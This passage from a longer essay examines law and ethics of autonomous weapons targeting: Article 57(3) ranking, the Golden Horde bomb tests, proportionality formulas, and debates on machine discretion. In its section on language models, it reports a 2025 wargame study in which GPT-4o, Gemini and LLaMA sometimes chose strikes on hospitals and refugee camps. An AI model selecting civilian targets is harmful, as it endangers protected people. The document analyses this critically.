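Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I applies to the ranking itself. When an attacker can choose between several military objectives to obtain a similar military advantage, it must select the one whose attack is expected to cause "the least danger to civilian lives and to civilian objects". Sari cites this provision to show that "select" has its ordinary meaning in the treaty, to choose among alternatives.

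If a system with one weapon left finds two equally valuable launchers, one in an open field and one beside a farmhouse, it must attack the one in the field. This holds even if the harm expected at the farmhouse would not be excessive under the proportionality test. The textbook formula has no term for danger to civilians, so a system that only minimised the value of surviving targets could choose the launcher beside the farmhouse because it was slightly easier to hit.

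The treaty does not define "similar", so software needs its own definition, and the obvious one, a fixed margin, can produce a circular ranking. Suppose the system treats values within one point of each other as similar and finds three launchers. The first is worth 10 and has three civilians nearby, the second is worth 9 with two, and the third is worth 8 with one. The second ranks above the first because their values are similar and attacking it would endanger fewer civilians, and the third ranks above the second for the same reason. But the first ranks above the third, because a gap of two points is too large to count as similar. Which launcher the system attacks may then depend on the order in which it compares them.

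People can prevent this by fixing a rule in the mandate. They might have the system compare every launcher only with the most valuable one, and then it picks the launcher worth 9. Or they might declare all launchers worth between 8 and 10 similar, and then it picks the one worth 8. Each rule is consistent, but the second protects one more person and gives up a point of military value. The commander should choose between them knowingly, because the choice determines how much military advantage to give up for civilian safety.

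A weapon can also compare only the targets it has found. If it finds the farmhouse launcher five minutes into the mission, it may not find the one in the field until an hour later. A system that attacks each target as soon as it qualifies will rarely face the choice that Article 57(3) describes. Searching first and then comparing makes that choice more common, but some launchers will have driven away by the time the system decides. If the military situation allows a delay, one way to make the choice possible is to instruct the system to search the whole area before using its last weapon.

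The attacker might get a similar advantage by hitting a rocket depot in a forest, far from the traffic in the square. A system authorized to attack only launchers cannot consider the depot, so the commander should compare the two targets during planning, before launch.

### How rankings go wrong

Even a lawful and consistent ranking can lead to poor choices, because target values go out of date quickly. A loaded launcher about to fire may be the most important target in the square, and five minutes later it may be an empty truck on its way to reload. NATO deals with this by keeping resources flexible so that staff can reassign them when priorities change. A weapon out of contact can update its ranking only within its mandate and from what its sensors detect, and an empty launch tube under a cover may look the same as a full one.

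Target values also depend on one another, but the basic formula adds them up as if they were independent. If a river has two bridges and the enemy needs only one, destroying a single bridge may achieve almost nothing, although the formula counts it as half the total value. Destroying a radar that guides three missile batteries achieves more than the formula counts, because the batteries then become less important. NATO analyses target systems partly to find such relationships before anyone assigns values.

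A ranking can favour easy targets over important ones if it undervalues the important ones. Suppose the command vehicle that serves the ten launchers is worth 10 and each weapon has a 0.3 chance of destroying it, while each parked launcher is worth 4 and each weapon has a 0.9 chance of destroying one. A weapon aimed at the command vehicle yields 3 on average and one aimed at a launcher yields 3.6, so all four weapons go to launchers, for an expected total of 14.4. That is the right choice if the values are right. But if losing the command vehicle would stop all ten launchers from firing, it is worth 40, and all four weapons should go to it, for an expected 30.4. Whoever entered 10 may have valued the vehicle as a lorry with radios and ignored its effect on the launchers.

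Counting strikes can also distract from the purpose of the attacks. NATO tells staff to assess how far the force has created the effects it wanted, whatever actions it took, and whether it is achieving its objectives. A report that the system attacked four vehicles and destroyed four launchers does not show whether it is. If the enemy moves the other six closer to the town and fires as many rockets as before, the commander has failed to protect the town. The problem would be worse if engineers used the count to improve the system, because software that learned from confirmed kills could come to favour vehicles in the open, whose wrecks are easy to photograph, over launchers hidden under trees.

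### Bombs that ranked targets in flight

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested a partial solution to outdated rankings. It fitted Small Diameter Bombs, a type of guided glide bomb, with radios and processors so they could share information and divide targets among themselves after release. Janes reported before the first test that the Air Force wanted such weapons to regroup and change their priorities if the enemy shot some of them down.

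Engineers gave the bombs a "playbook" of approved group behaviours that the bombs could switch on or off when certain conditions arose. Rules loaded before launch set out which options were acceptable and what to do if none was available. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that on the first flight, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs. They detected a device that was jamming satellite navigation signals, used their rules to rank it below other targets, and then identified the two highest-priority targets. But a faulty software load kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system, and both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

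According to AFRL (2021), four bombs flown on 19 February 2021 identified a target that appeared during the flight, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them in a coordinated sequence. AFRL also reports that in the last test, on 25 May, a ground station ordered six bombs to attack a new high-priority target, and two of them hit one target together. The new ranking in that test came from outside the group, which solves the problem of outdated values only while the radio link works.

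AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* (2022) calls the weapons semi-autonomous. Under that description, people choose the possible targets during planning, and the bombs choose the order of attack and how to divide the targets among themselves. The target that appeared in the second test may not fit that description. AFRL does not say whether planners had listed that particular object as a possible target or had approved only its type. If they had listed it, the bombs only reordered a human list. If they had approved only its type, the bombs selected a target in the sense that the Pentagon's directive reserves for autonomous weapons.

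The three flights showed that a group of bombs can apply preset priorities to what they detect. They offer little evidence of how well such rankings would work in a square full of lorries, because they involved 12 bombs on test ranges, and AFRL mentions no decoys or civilian objects and gives no rate of ranking errors. AFRL said after the first flight that it had no plans to put the technology into service on these bombs. It cancelled the remaining flight demonstrations, which would have included decoys launched from aircraft, and moved the work to a simulation environment called the Colosseum.

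### What language models chose in simulations

Researchers have begun to try language models for the same task. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a model repeatedly decides which target each simulated interceptor should chase to protect a set of assets. A standard algorithm makes the first assignment. At each later step, the model receives the current positions and speeds and the previous assignment, then proposes a new one. Ordinary code checks the proposal against fixed rules before the interceptors act on it, so the model does not control them directly. The system does not assess whether something is a lawful target.

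*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) directly examined how models choose targets by putting GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in charge of invented countries during an air war. Each simulation had six countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regional settings.

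| Per simulation | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one civilian strike | about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| Average number of civilian strikes | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average number of dual-use strikes | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Expected civilian deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected civilian deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

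The six countries together could take 252 actions per simulation, so even LLaMA chose a civilian strike less than 2 per cent of the time. The averages are also rough because there were only 30 simulations per model. The 95 per cent interval for LLaMA's civilian strikes runs from 2.0 to 4.9, and only the gap between LLaMA and Gemini is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Region made no clear difference to civilian strikes.

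The casualty figures are cruder. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed value, averaged from three historical attacks, so a hospital always counts as 210 deaths and a bridge as 5. Strikes on military targets count as zero, so bombing a command bunker under a block of flats would add nothing to a model's total. The rise over time therefore means that the models chose worse targets as the war went on, but the figures do not predict how many people would die.

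The study has other limitations, and its results can't be used to estimate how often a current military system would choose a hospital. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. All six countries ran on the same model and reacted to one another, so some of the escalation may come from the game's setup. Drinkall did not test human players for comparison, and AI companies have since released several newer generations of models.

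The results are more informative about filters. The list openly labeled its civilian targets, so no model chose a hospital by misidentifying it as a barracks. A few lines of ordinary code could have deleted the five civilian entries, which would have prevented all of these strikes without removing any military targets. Dual-use strikes were at least four times as common with every model, but deleting those entries would also rule out attacks that the law sometimes permits. If they stay on the list, somebody has to judge each bridge and power station on the facts.

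Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The same applies to updating one. If a force replaced the model behind its ranking software, the top-ranked targets could change under identical orders from the commander, so staff would have to repeat their tests with each new model.

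## Weighing harm to civilians once a target is chosen

Suppose the system in the launcher mission has picked a launcher parked ten metres from a farmhouse as its next target. The launcher is a military objective, but the rule of proportionality still forbids an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians. The commander who launched the system an hour ago knew the area and the type of target, but not that a launcher would be beside this house.

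### Why the answer depends on the place and the moment

Suppose five people live in the house, and a strike on the launcher would kill 40 per cent of those inside. The table gives the expected deaths from the same weapon at four moments.

| Moment | Launcher | People inside, on average | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | Loaded | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 11 a.m. | Loaded | 1 | 0.4 |
| 11.05 a.m. | Empty after firing | 1 | 0.4 |
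| 9 p.m., after seven refugees move in | Loaded | 10.8 | 4.3 |

The expected harm changes with the hour, and the advantage of destroying the launcher drops within five minutes. According to the ICRC (2026), the advantage also depends on the wider military situation, so destroying two identical objects can bring different advantages at different stages of a campaign.

Sari concludes that people cannot finish the assessment before launch, because they cannot estimate the civilian harm or the military advantage without knowing what the target is, what it does, where it is and what surrounds it. His more basic legal point is that the rule covers attacks directed at a particular military objective, so in his view it does not apply until the system has chosen one. The duty to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm has the same problem, because nobody can decide to strike from the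 side away from a nearby house before knowing where the house is.

The ICRC holds that people must judge every possible strike before they activate the system. The treaty's wording gives this view some support, because it requires planners to "refrain from deciding to launch" an excessive attack, and with an autonomous weapon a person decides only before release. Sari also holds the commander responsible, because people who cannot complete a duty before launch must still arrange for somebody or something to complete it afterwards.

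Staff could try to meet the ICRC's demand with a worst-case estimate. Suppose no farmhouse in the western half of the square has more than eight residents, and a strike beside any of them would kill about three people even if everyone were at home. If three deaths would not be excessive for the least valuable launcher that the mandate covers, no foreseeable strike would cause excessive harm. But that launcher may be empty, and three deaths could well be too many for an empty launcher. If so, the commander would have to limit the mandate to launchers that are preparing to fire.

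An average would not show how many people a particular strike would kill. If striking nine launchers would kill nobody and striking a tenth, beside a house, would kill three people, the average is 0.3 deaths per strike, which doesn't match any of the ten strikes.

The worst-case estimate also fails if refugees fill a farmhouse after launch. Sari cites the lawyer Daniele Amoroso, who thinks planners can settle proportionality in advance only for non-loitering weapons used in deliberate, planned attacks. The launcher system searches for two hours, so it doesn't qualify.

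States also disagree about how much of an attack to weigh at once, and some insist on assessing the advantage of the whole attack rather than its isolated parts. Suppose the system destroys three launchers in open fields and a fourth beside the crowded house. A commander assessing the whole attack might weigh the 4.3 expected deaths against all four launchers. If each strike is judged separately, the same deaths are weighed against the fourth launcher alone.

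### How staff estimate the harm today

In collateral damage estimation, military staff work out how far a weapon's blast and fragments will reach, what lies within that distance, and how many people are likely to be there. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, lists casualty models, blast-radius calculations and risk tables among the tools. She expects decision-support software to produce more of these figures, using data on earlier strikes.

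Some armed forces then compare the estimate with a preset limit, the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. If the projected number of civilian deaths is below the limit, a strike may go ahead without higher approval or further legal steps. The United States has used such limits, as have allies in coalition operations such as the campaign against Islamic State. Dorsey also cites a 2024 report by +972 Magazine about Gaza. An Israeli operator told the magazine that forces needed no special permission to bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if the strike would kill 20 civilians. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account.

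A cutoff can be a sensible way to divide work, because it keeps routine decisions at a low level and sends the worst cases to someone senior. But Dorsey fears that staff will assume a strike is lawful just because it falls below the cutoff, and that commanders will anchor their judgement to the first figure they see.

A cutoff also doesn't limit the total. With a cutoff of five, a force could carry out 200 strikes with four expected deaths each, 800 in all, without referring any of them to a senior commander. When the estimate is uncertain, say anywhere from three to eight, staff in a hurry have a reason to write down four.

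Proportionality covers injuries and damage to civilian objects as well as deaths, so casualty figures leave out much of the relevant harm. A strike that kills nobody but destroys the only bakery in a village still causes harm that counts. The ICRC also includes indirect harm, often called reverberating effects, as long as the attack causes it and it is reasonably foreseeable, with no limit of time or distance. If the strike on the launcher cuts a cable that powers the waterworks, and staff could have foreseen that people in the town would fall ill two weeks later, that illness belongs in the estimate, though a count of the people inside the blast radius would miss it.

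An estimate can also be wrong about the harm it does include. Staff may know how many people usually live in a farmhouse but not that seven refugees arrived this evening. A calculation based only on the attacker's warhead will underestimate the harm if the rockets on the launcher also explode.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Engineers have tried to build the comparison into a machine. The best-known early attempt is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed in the late 2000s. It is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out, and it can block the attack.

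The governor receives the proposed attack, the robot's information about the target and its surroundings, and a stored list of constraints that people have written from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It first checks the constraints, and the robot may attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one order requires the attack. The governor then looks for a combination of available weapon, aiming point and firing position that would destroy the target while keeping civilian harm within a limit, which rises with the target's military importance. If no combination qualifies, the robot holds fire.

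At the farmhouse, the governor might reject a large bomb and accept a small missile that strikes the far side of the launcher. It can do so only if the robot has already identified the vehicle as a launcher and the building as a home. If the recognition software has labelled the house a barn, the calculation will be based on wrong facts, even if it has no errors of its own. The design also assumes that somebody has decided how many civilian deaths each level of importance can justify. Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in simulations, where the programmers could supply the facts.

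### The 2022 design

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers set out a more complete plan in a 2022 workshop paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. They start from the stages of the targeting cycle and turn the legal tests at each stage into formulae.

Their system takes in intelligence about the situation, the commander's goals and the requirements of weapons treaties. It then works in five steps.

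1. It lists the attacks that are possible, each with its own target, weapon and timing.
2. It predicts what each attack might lead to, and how likely each result is.
3. It scores every result for military advantage, civilian life and other values. People first label sample results with numbers, and a machine-learning model extends their labels to new cases.
4. It combines scores and probabilities into an expected military advantage (MA) and an expected incidental harm (IH) for each attack.
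5. It removes attacks that break a treaty, miss the commander's goals, cause disproportionate harm, or fail either of two tests for reducing harm. It ranks whatever is left by military advantage.

The proportionality test in the last step is short. An attack is legal if

IH / MA ≤ p,

where p is the greatest amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify.

Suppose a loaded launcher is worth 10, an empty one is worth 1, and p is 0.3. Of the four moments at the farmhouse, the formula allows the attacks at 3 a.m. (0.18) and 11 a.m. (0.04). It forbids the attack on the empty launcher (0.4) and the one after the refugees arrive (0.43). If p were 0.15, it would allow only the attack at 11 a.m. If p were 0.45, it would allow all four. Whoever chooses p and the value of a launcher therefore largely decides who may be killed. The paper gives no value for p and no method for finding one.

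The two tests for reducing harm can also conflict. The first selects the attack with the least harm per unit of advantage. The second, based on the duty to choose the less harmful of two similar targets, selects the attack with less harm overall. Suppose destroying launcher A would give an advantage of 10 and kill 2 people on average, while destroying launcher B would give an advantage of 9 and kill 1.9. Only A passes the first test, because it causes less harm per unit of advantage (0.20 against 0.21). If the software treats 10 and 9 as similar, only B passes the second. An attack has to pass every test, so the system would attack neither, though nobody had deliberately chosen that outcome. Holding fire may still be the safer error here.

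Kwik and colleagues place the duty of distinction early in the targeting cycle, but none of the filters they list checks whether a target is a military objective. Their plan assumes that the system checks this while drawing up its list of possible attacks. They concede that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, though they expect easier tasks, such as telling military from civilian aircraft, to become feasible soon. They describe their aim as exploratory and make no claim about how engineers would build each module, or whether they could.

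The design has one clear advantage over a single neural network that only outputs "attack" or "hold fire". Its legal tests are explicit rules, so an investigator could see that the system compared 0.18 with 0.3. The investigator might still be unable to find out why the system predicted 1.8 deaths, because Kwik and colleagues allow opaque machine learning in the steps that produce the scores. They defend this by pointing out that human assessments of advantage and harm are subjective too, but an investigator can at least ask a commander who he thought was in the house.

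### Whether a launcher and a life share a scale

Both designs need an exchange rate between military advantage and civilian lives, and many lawyers think none exists. Military advantage is about winning a war, while the value of a child's life does not depend on who wins. No unit measures both, and the law does not set a rate. Dorsey writes that lives are not mere numbers and that nobody can set absolute numerical values for proportionality in advance. Drawing on conversations with senior military lawyers, she adds that the assessment is meant to be difficult because of what is at stake.

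Software makes this problem harder to avoid. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that a human commander does not put either quantity into numbers, but an autonomous system needs numbers it can compare. To produce a single figure for harm, it also needs numerical weights for different kinds of harm, such as a death and a destroyed home.

The usual reply is that commanders compare military advantage and civilian harm anyway. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor accepted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh them differently. It proposed the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard. Dorsey describes this as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information available at the time.

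Civilian harm and military advantage can be compared without a common unit, much as judges match a prison sentence to a crime. Almost any officer would agree that killing fifty civilians to destroy an empty launcher is excessive, and that breaking a farmhouse window to destroy a loaded one is not. But agreement on extreme cases does not produce a number for the cases in between, where software would need one.

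Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the law requires a particular analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He relies on Masahiro Kurosaki, who writes that the proportionality rule developed through the reasonable commander standard but is not intrinsically tied to the judgement of human commanders. On this view, a state may let a machine apply the rule, but only if the machine can do so adequately. Jensen leaves open whether technology will reach that point.

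His argument is stronger on the law than on how anyone would show that a machine is adequate. Engineers can test whether software recognises a launcher because they can check its answer against a fact, but no fact settles whether 1.8 deaths are excessive. The nearest substitute would be to give many commanders the same cases and see whether the software's answers fall within the range of theirs. But if five of ten officers approved the attack at 3 a.m., the software would match half of them whichever answer it gave. Neither Jensen nor Kwik and colleagues report a test of this kind.

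The software may also learn to treat 15 civilian deaths as ordinary if the people who label its training examples work under a cutoff of 20. Dorsey quotes a 2024 ICRC warning that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules will cause death and destruction faster and on a larger scale.

### Three ways to handle a target found after launch

Sari identifies three options for people who send out a weapon that finds its own targets. They can bring a person back to make the assessment, delegate it to the system, or programme the system to break off an attack that would put civilians at risk. Each option leads to a different result for the launcher beside the farmhouse.

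The system can bring a person back into the decision, so the weapon is no longer autonomous for this strike. It sends its video and the location to an officer, then circles and waits. The officer may have information that the system lacks, such as whether the village has been evacuated, and can have another drone look at the back of the house.

Sari considers this possible but says it would almost certainly slow the process down. If there is a 5 per cent chance each minute that the launcher drives away, there is only a 60 per cent chance that it will still be there after ten minutes. It may also fire while the officer is deciding. And the commander may have chosen an autonomous weapon because of enemy jamming, in which case the video never arrives. Even when it does, the officer can judge only from what the system can show, and a picture of a dark house at 3 a.m. does not show who is asleep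 in it.

**Delegating the assessment.** Before launch, staff set a value for the launcher. The system then estimates who is in the house and applies a threshold, which it can do in seconds and without a radio link. If the software counts only the people its camera detects, it will count nobody and attack. If it assumes that a normal number of residents are at home, it will estimate 1.8 deaths and still attack when p is 0.3. On the evening when the refugees have moved in, the correct figure is 4.3, which is above the threshold, but the system has no way to detect that they are there.

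Such an error harms the people in the house. Sari reports near universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and that present AI cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements it requires. Jensen is more hopeful about future autonomous systems, which he expects to loiter longer than people can and collect more information before an attack. A system that watched the farmhouse all afternoon might have seen the refugees arrive. The launcher system could not watch it that long because it had only two hours to cover the whole square.

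Delegation also has to cover the time between the decision to attack and the impact. Jensen says that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack when new evidence arrives, whether from outside or from its own sensors, though he accepts that some attacks cannot be stopped once they are under way. If a child runs out of the house, a munition diving at the launcher may still be able to turn away, but a missile that an aircraft has already released may not. A system that fires such missiles therefore has to estimate who will be near the launcher when the missile lands.

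An abort condition that spares any target near civilians is much easier for software to apply than a proportionality test, but someone still has to define when civilians are in danger. A camera would miss a family asleep indoors, so the safer version treats every house as occupied and spares any launcher beside one. If the condition also protects property, it would spare a launcher beside an empty barn too. Sari expects that avoiding all harm to civilian objects will be harder for these systems than avoiding harm to people.

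If the system holds fire on launchers beside houses, it may spare a launcher it could lawfully have destroyed, and that launcher's next salvo may kill more people in the town than the strike would have killed in the house. The enemy can also learn the rule. If three of the ten launchers are beside houses on the first day, the system can still attack the other seven. Once crews notice which launchers survive, they may park all ten beside houses. The system could then attack none of them, and more families would be next to a target that other weapons might still attack.

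A commander can combine the options. The mandate might require the system to ask an officer whenever it finds a launcher near a building, and to break off if no answer arrives within five minutes. A person then makes the decision about the farmhouse if the radio works, but the launcher escapes if the enemy jams the radio. The mission therefore loses most under jamming, which is also when the commander has the strongest reason to send an autonomous weapon.

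## Holding fire when an attack is permitted

Suppose the system in the launcher mission finds a loaded launcher alone in a field. It is 99 per cent sure of the match, no civilians live nearby, and the mandate covers the vehicle. The laws of war permit the attack but do not require it. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) points out that these laws never oblige soldiers to attack lawful targets. An order may oblige them, but whoever gave it could have given a different one.

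### Three things people call discretion

Critics of autonomous weapons often object that machines lack discretion. The word covers three different abilities.

A person may have to apply a vague standard to a particular case, such as whether a strike would do excessive harm to a family in a farmhouse, or whether a man lying in a ditch is too badly wounded to fight. The law requires a decision. Reasonable officers may differ, but some answers are plainly wrong.

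A person may also depart from a general instruction because it does not fit the case. Suppose a launcher has broken down on a bridge that the commander's own troops need to cross the next morning. The launcher is a lawful target within the mandate, but destroying it there would spoil the commander's plan. A drone crew who knew the plan would hold fire and call headquarters. The system has a target profile, an area and a threshold, but no information about the crossing.

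Finally, a person may spare someone the law allows them to kill. Suppose an enemy soldier from a launcher's crew is washing in a river, a hundred metres from his vehicle. He has neither surrendered nor been wounded, so the laws of war allow a sniper to shoot him, but they do not require it.

Progress on one of these abilities may not improve the others. Better sensors would help a weapon distinguish the bathing soldier from a farmer more reliably, but would not give it a reason to spare the soldier. A system with the commander's full plan could avoid attacking the bridge and still misjudge the farmhouse.

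### The naked soldier

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who came upon an enemy bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun, and chose not to shoot. One comes from George Orwell, who was fighting in the Spanish Civil War when a half-dressed man, presumably carrying a message to an officer, jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot and would probably have missed. He also held back because, he wrote, "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'" but a fellow creature.

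Walzer thinks the refusal to kill such men is central to the rules of war, because it recognises the enemy as a person whose life is worth as much as one's own, though he does not claim that killing them breaks those rules.

Shany and Shereshevsky build their case against autonomous weapons on these stories. They accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law better than soldiers do. They object that once a machine replaces the soldier, nobody at the point of attack can refuse. They quote the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who says that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise", and Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who feared the loss of moments when a soldier thinks "it's lawful, but it's awful". Unlike writers who rely on compassion, they value the choice itself, even if a soldier makes it on a whim. The man in the river can hope that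 whoever is aiming at him will change their mind, and Shany and Shereshevsky count that hope as part of human dignity.

They also argue that soldiers use only some of the force the law permits, which keeps wars smaller than they could lawfully be, and that machines attacking every permitted target would use all of it.

The argument about scale is weaker against the launcher mission, because its mandate allows only four attacks on one type of vehicle and so excludes most lawful targets. Commanders can rule out attacks on whole classes of lawful target in advance, and they do so whenever rules of engagement are stricter than the law. But they cannot rule out an attack on the man with the trousers this way, because no planner would have imagined his case.

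The strength of the argument about hope depends on how humans would otherwise fight. An artillery crew shelling a position twenty kilometres away can't see that a soldier is bathing, so replacing its shells with an autonomous weapon removes little hope of being spared. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics romanticise war by assuming that most killing happens face to face. The loss is greater when the weapon replaces a rifleman or a Reaper drone crew, who could see the soldier bathing and hold fire.

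Shany and Shereshevsky concede that no explicit rule of the law of armed conflict requires a human to make the choice. They look for support in general principles of humanity and, more confidently, in human rights law. But their premise that soldiers may decline to shoot falls well short of showing that an army has a legal duty to always keep someone present who might decline.

They add that if machines dramatically reduced suffering, that benefit could outweigh the objection, and that machines that copied human restraint would weaken it. They see few signs that states plan to build machines with such restraint, and they doubt that mercy programmed in advance would leave the outcome open in the way that matters to them.

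### The case that discretion is a duty

Two law professors, Lieblich and Benvenisti, go further and argue that those who use force have a legal duty to keep exercising discretion. They first published the argument in *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) and developed it in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016). Lieblich summarised it for government experts in Geneva in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016).

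The argument begins with a rule for government officials, which lawyers call the ban on fettering discretion. An official who decides on licences, for example, must consider each application and may not commit beforehand to refuse every application of a certain kind. Lieblich gives two reasons for the rule. A person deserves to have an official look at his own case, and officials who cannot adjust will decide badly in the long run because nobody foresees every case.

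He then argues that war has become a kind of government. Most wars now set a strong state against an armed group, often in a territory without a working government to protect the inhabitants. The attacker decides the fate of individuals there and should owe them some of what an official owes the public. Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which he reads as a duty to exercise discretion until the last moment before firing. In his view, an autonomous weapon cannot do this because it follows an algorithm written earlier and lacks metacognition, the ability to reflect on its own reasoning. Launching one therefore binds the attacker's discretion in advance, which he considers arbitrary even if a particular strike turns out well.

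The comparison with government fits a drone campaign over a collapsed state much better than a war between two armies with artillery, such as the one in Ukraine, where much of the new autonomy is now in use. Lieblich extends the argument to enemy soldiers by saying that the usual moral reason for attacking them is the threat they pose, so somebody must be able to notice when a soldier no longer poses one. This supports a duty to look for surrender and injury more strongly than it supports a duty to consider each healthy soldier's case afresh.

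Administrative law also tolerates rules more than he suggests. In *British Oxygen*, a British case he cites, a ministry refused grants for any item costing less than £25. The judges upheld the policy because an authority may follow a rule as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, an army could use machines that follow rules, provided new facts could still reach a person able to change the outcome. The launcher mission meets this condition only while the radio isn't jammed.

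The argument relies heavily on the phrase "constant care", which concerns civilians and sets a level of care without saying how anyone should reach a decision. Lieblich concedes that the law of war does not refer directly to administrative law and claims only a resemblance. His premise about machines may also become outdated. In 2016 he had pre-programmed algorithms in mind, and he limited his conclusion to machines that cannot exercise true discretion. Software that learns or makes its own plans fits that description less well, although it is also harder to predict.

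He anticipates the objection that a soldier cannot reconsider after firing a bullet either, and replies that circumstances hardly change in the moment before it lands. That works for bullets, but a cruise missile that flies for an hour to a fixed address commits its user for longer than a drone that searches a field for ten minutes. On this reasoning, the time between the last human decision and the impact is what matters, and it can be longer for a weapon aimed at a preselected target than for an autonomous one. Landmines can wait for years, which he takes as a reason to be suspicious of them.

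Another objection is that the commander exercised judgement when launching the weapon. Lieblich answers that if the commander cannot predict what the system will do, nobody has judged the case, and if the commander can predict it exactly, the system is too simple to meet the law's complex standards. But a simple system may be good enough where nothing complex can happen, as in a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships. Lieblich replies that such surroundings are rare in modern war, but according to the ICRC, they are where armed forces mostly use these weapons.

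Soldiers have less discretion than the argument assumes. A gunner ordered to shell a crossroads does not weigh whether to shell it, because the order is meant to settle that question, and the law expects him to refuse only if the order is manifestly unlawful. Most of the discretion lies with the commander, who also decides whether to launch an autonomous weapon. The gunner differs from the weapon in one respect, which is that if he hears a school bus has stopped at the crossroads, he can tell his commander before he fires.

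The argument is therefore a good reason to keep missions short and to have a working means of recall, but it does not show that every launch of an autonomous weapon is unlawful.

### Whether judgement can be written down

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement, which needs abilities, such as moral imagination, that machines cannot in principle have. They add that even a machine that made the same choices as a good person would not make them for the right reasons.

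Orwell's runner shows why the first claim is plausible. A programmer who had read the story could add a rule about men holding up their trousers, but the next case would involve something else, and the rule for it would again be written too late.

A machine can show restraint without a complete list of cases, however, because a rule can spare more people than necessary. "Attack nobody who is not holding a weapon" would protect the soldier holding up his trousers, the one bathing and the one with a cigarette. It would also let every unarmed messenger through, including one carrying an order to attack, as Orwell's runner may have been, whereas a soldier can spare one man and shoot the next. Software can also learn from examples that nobody has turned into rules, so a machine might be able to imitate soldiers' choices even if the rules are hard to write. The objection about reasons would remain,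 but it concerns the moral quality of the act and does not affect whether the man in the river survives.

Heller thinks the whole debate overstates what machines do. In his view, a weapon does not decide anything. It carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so when it kills, a human has decided to kill. Purves and his co-authors, whom he quotes, say that the purpose of such a weapon is "to discriminate on its own between targets and courses of action". Both descriptions fit the launcher mission, since people chose launchers as the type of target and the system picks out the particular launcher. Heller argues persuasively that the machine has not taken over a moral choice. But he does not answer the point about the bather, because the commander who made the decision cannot revise it when the man wades into the water.

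The ICRC makes a narrower claim, that people cannot delegate legal determinations to a machine. It argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities that can apply the law only through human beings, and that some of the duties expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sari rejects the claim, partly because the equally authentic French text does not limit the phrase to natural persons.

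Whoever is right, the ICRC's claim protects less discretion than it may seem. A commander could meet its requirement before launch by choosing a stretch of sea where only enemy submarines can trigger the weapon. That would not satisfy Lieblich, who wants discretion until the last moment. It would not satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky either, because nobody could choose to spare the crew.

### What people do with the freedom to choose

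Soldiers can show mercy, but they can also panic or take revenge. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper. He says psychological research shows that fear, anger, social bias and physical limits distort human decisions, especially in danger. He thinks the benefits of compassion in combat are far smaller than the harm from emotions such as stress and anger, and notes that compassion can also lead to bad results.

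The dispute depends partly on how often soldiers show mercy and how often soldiers and machines wrongly kill civilians, as an invented example shows. Suppose that during a campaign soldiers spare 10 enemies whom they could lawfully have shot, and kill 15 civilians out of fear or anger. Machines that killed those 10 enemies and 5 civilians by mistake would cause the same total number of deaths. If the soldiers spared 50 enemies and the machines killed them all, the machines would cause 40 more deaths than the soldiers. Anyone who thinks civilian deaths should count for more than soldiers' deaths would favour the machines in the first case and might do so in the second. Orwell's story establishes only that soldiers sometimes show mercy, not how often.

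Machines have one advantage over soldiers that does not depend on emotion. A soldier who sees a figure raise something long and dark may shoot because waiting could get him killed, whereas a machine that waits risks only itself. Lieblich agrees that a machine should not kill merely to preserve itself, since this would amount to killing in defence of property. He considers an exception for a rescue robot whose destruction would also kill the person it is saving, but thinks that recognising such a case would take real discretion. The advantage disappears when a machine guards people, because waiting then puts them at risk, as when a ship's gun protects its crew. The advantage also depends on orders, since a commander with few drones left may not want them to wait.

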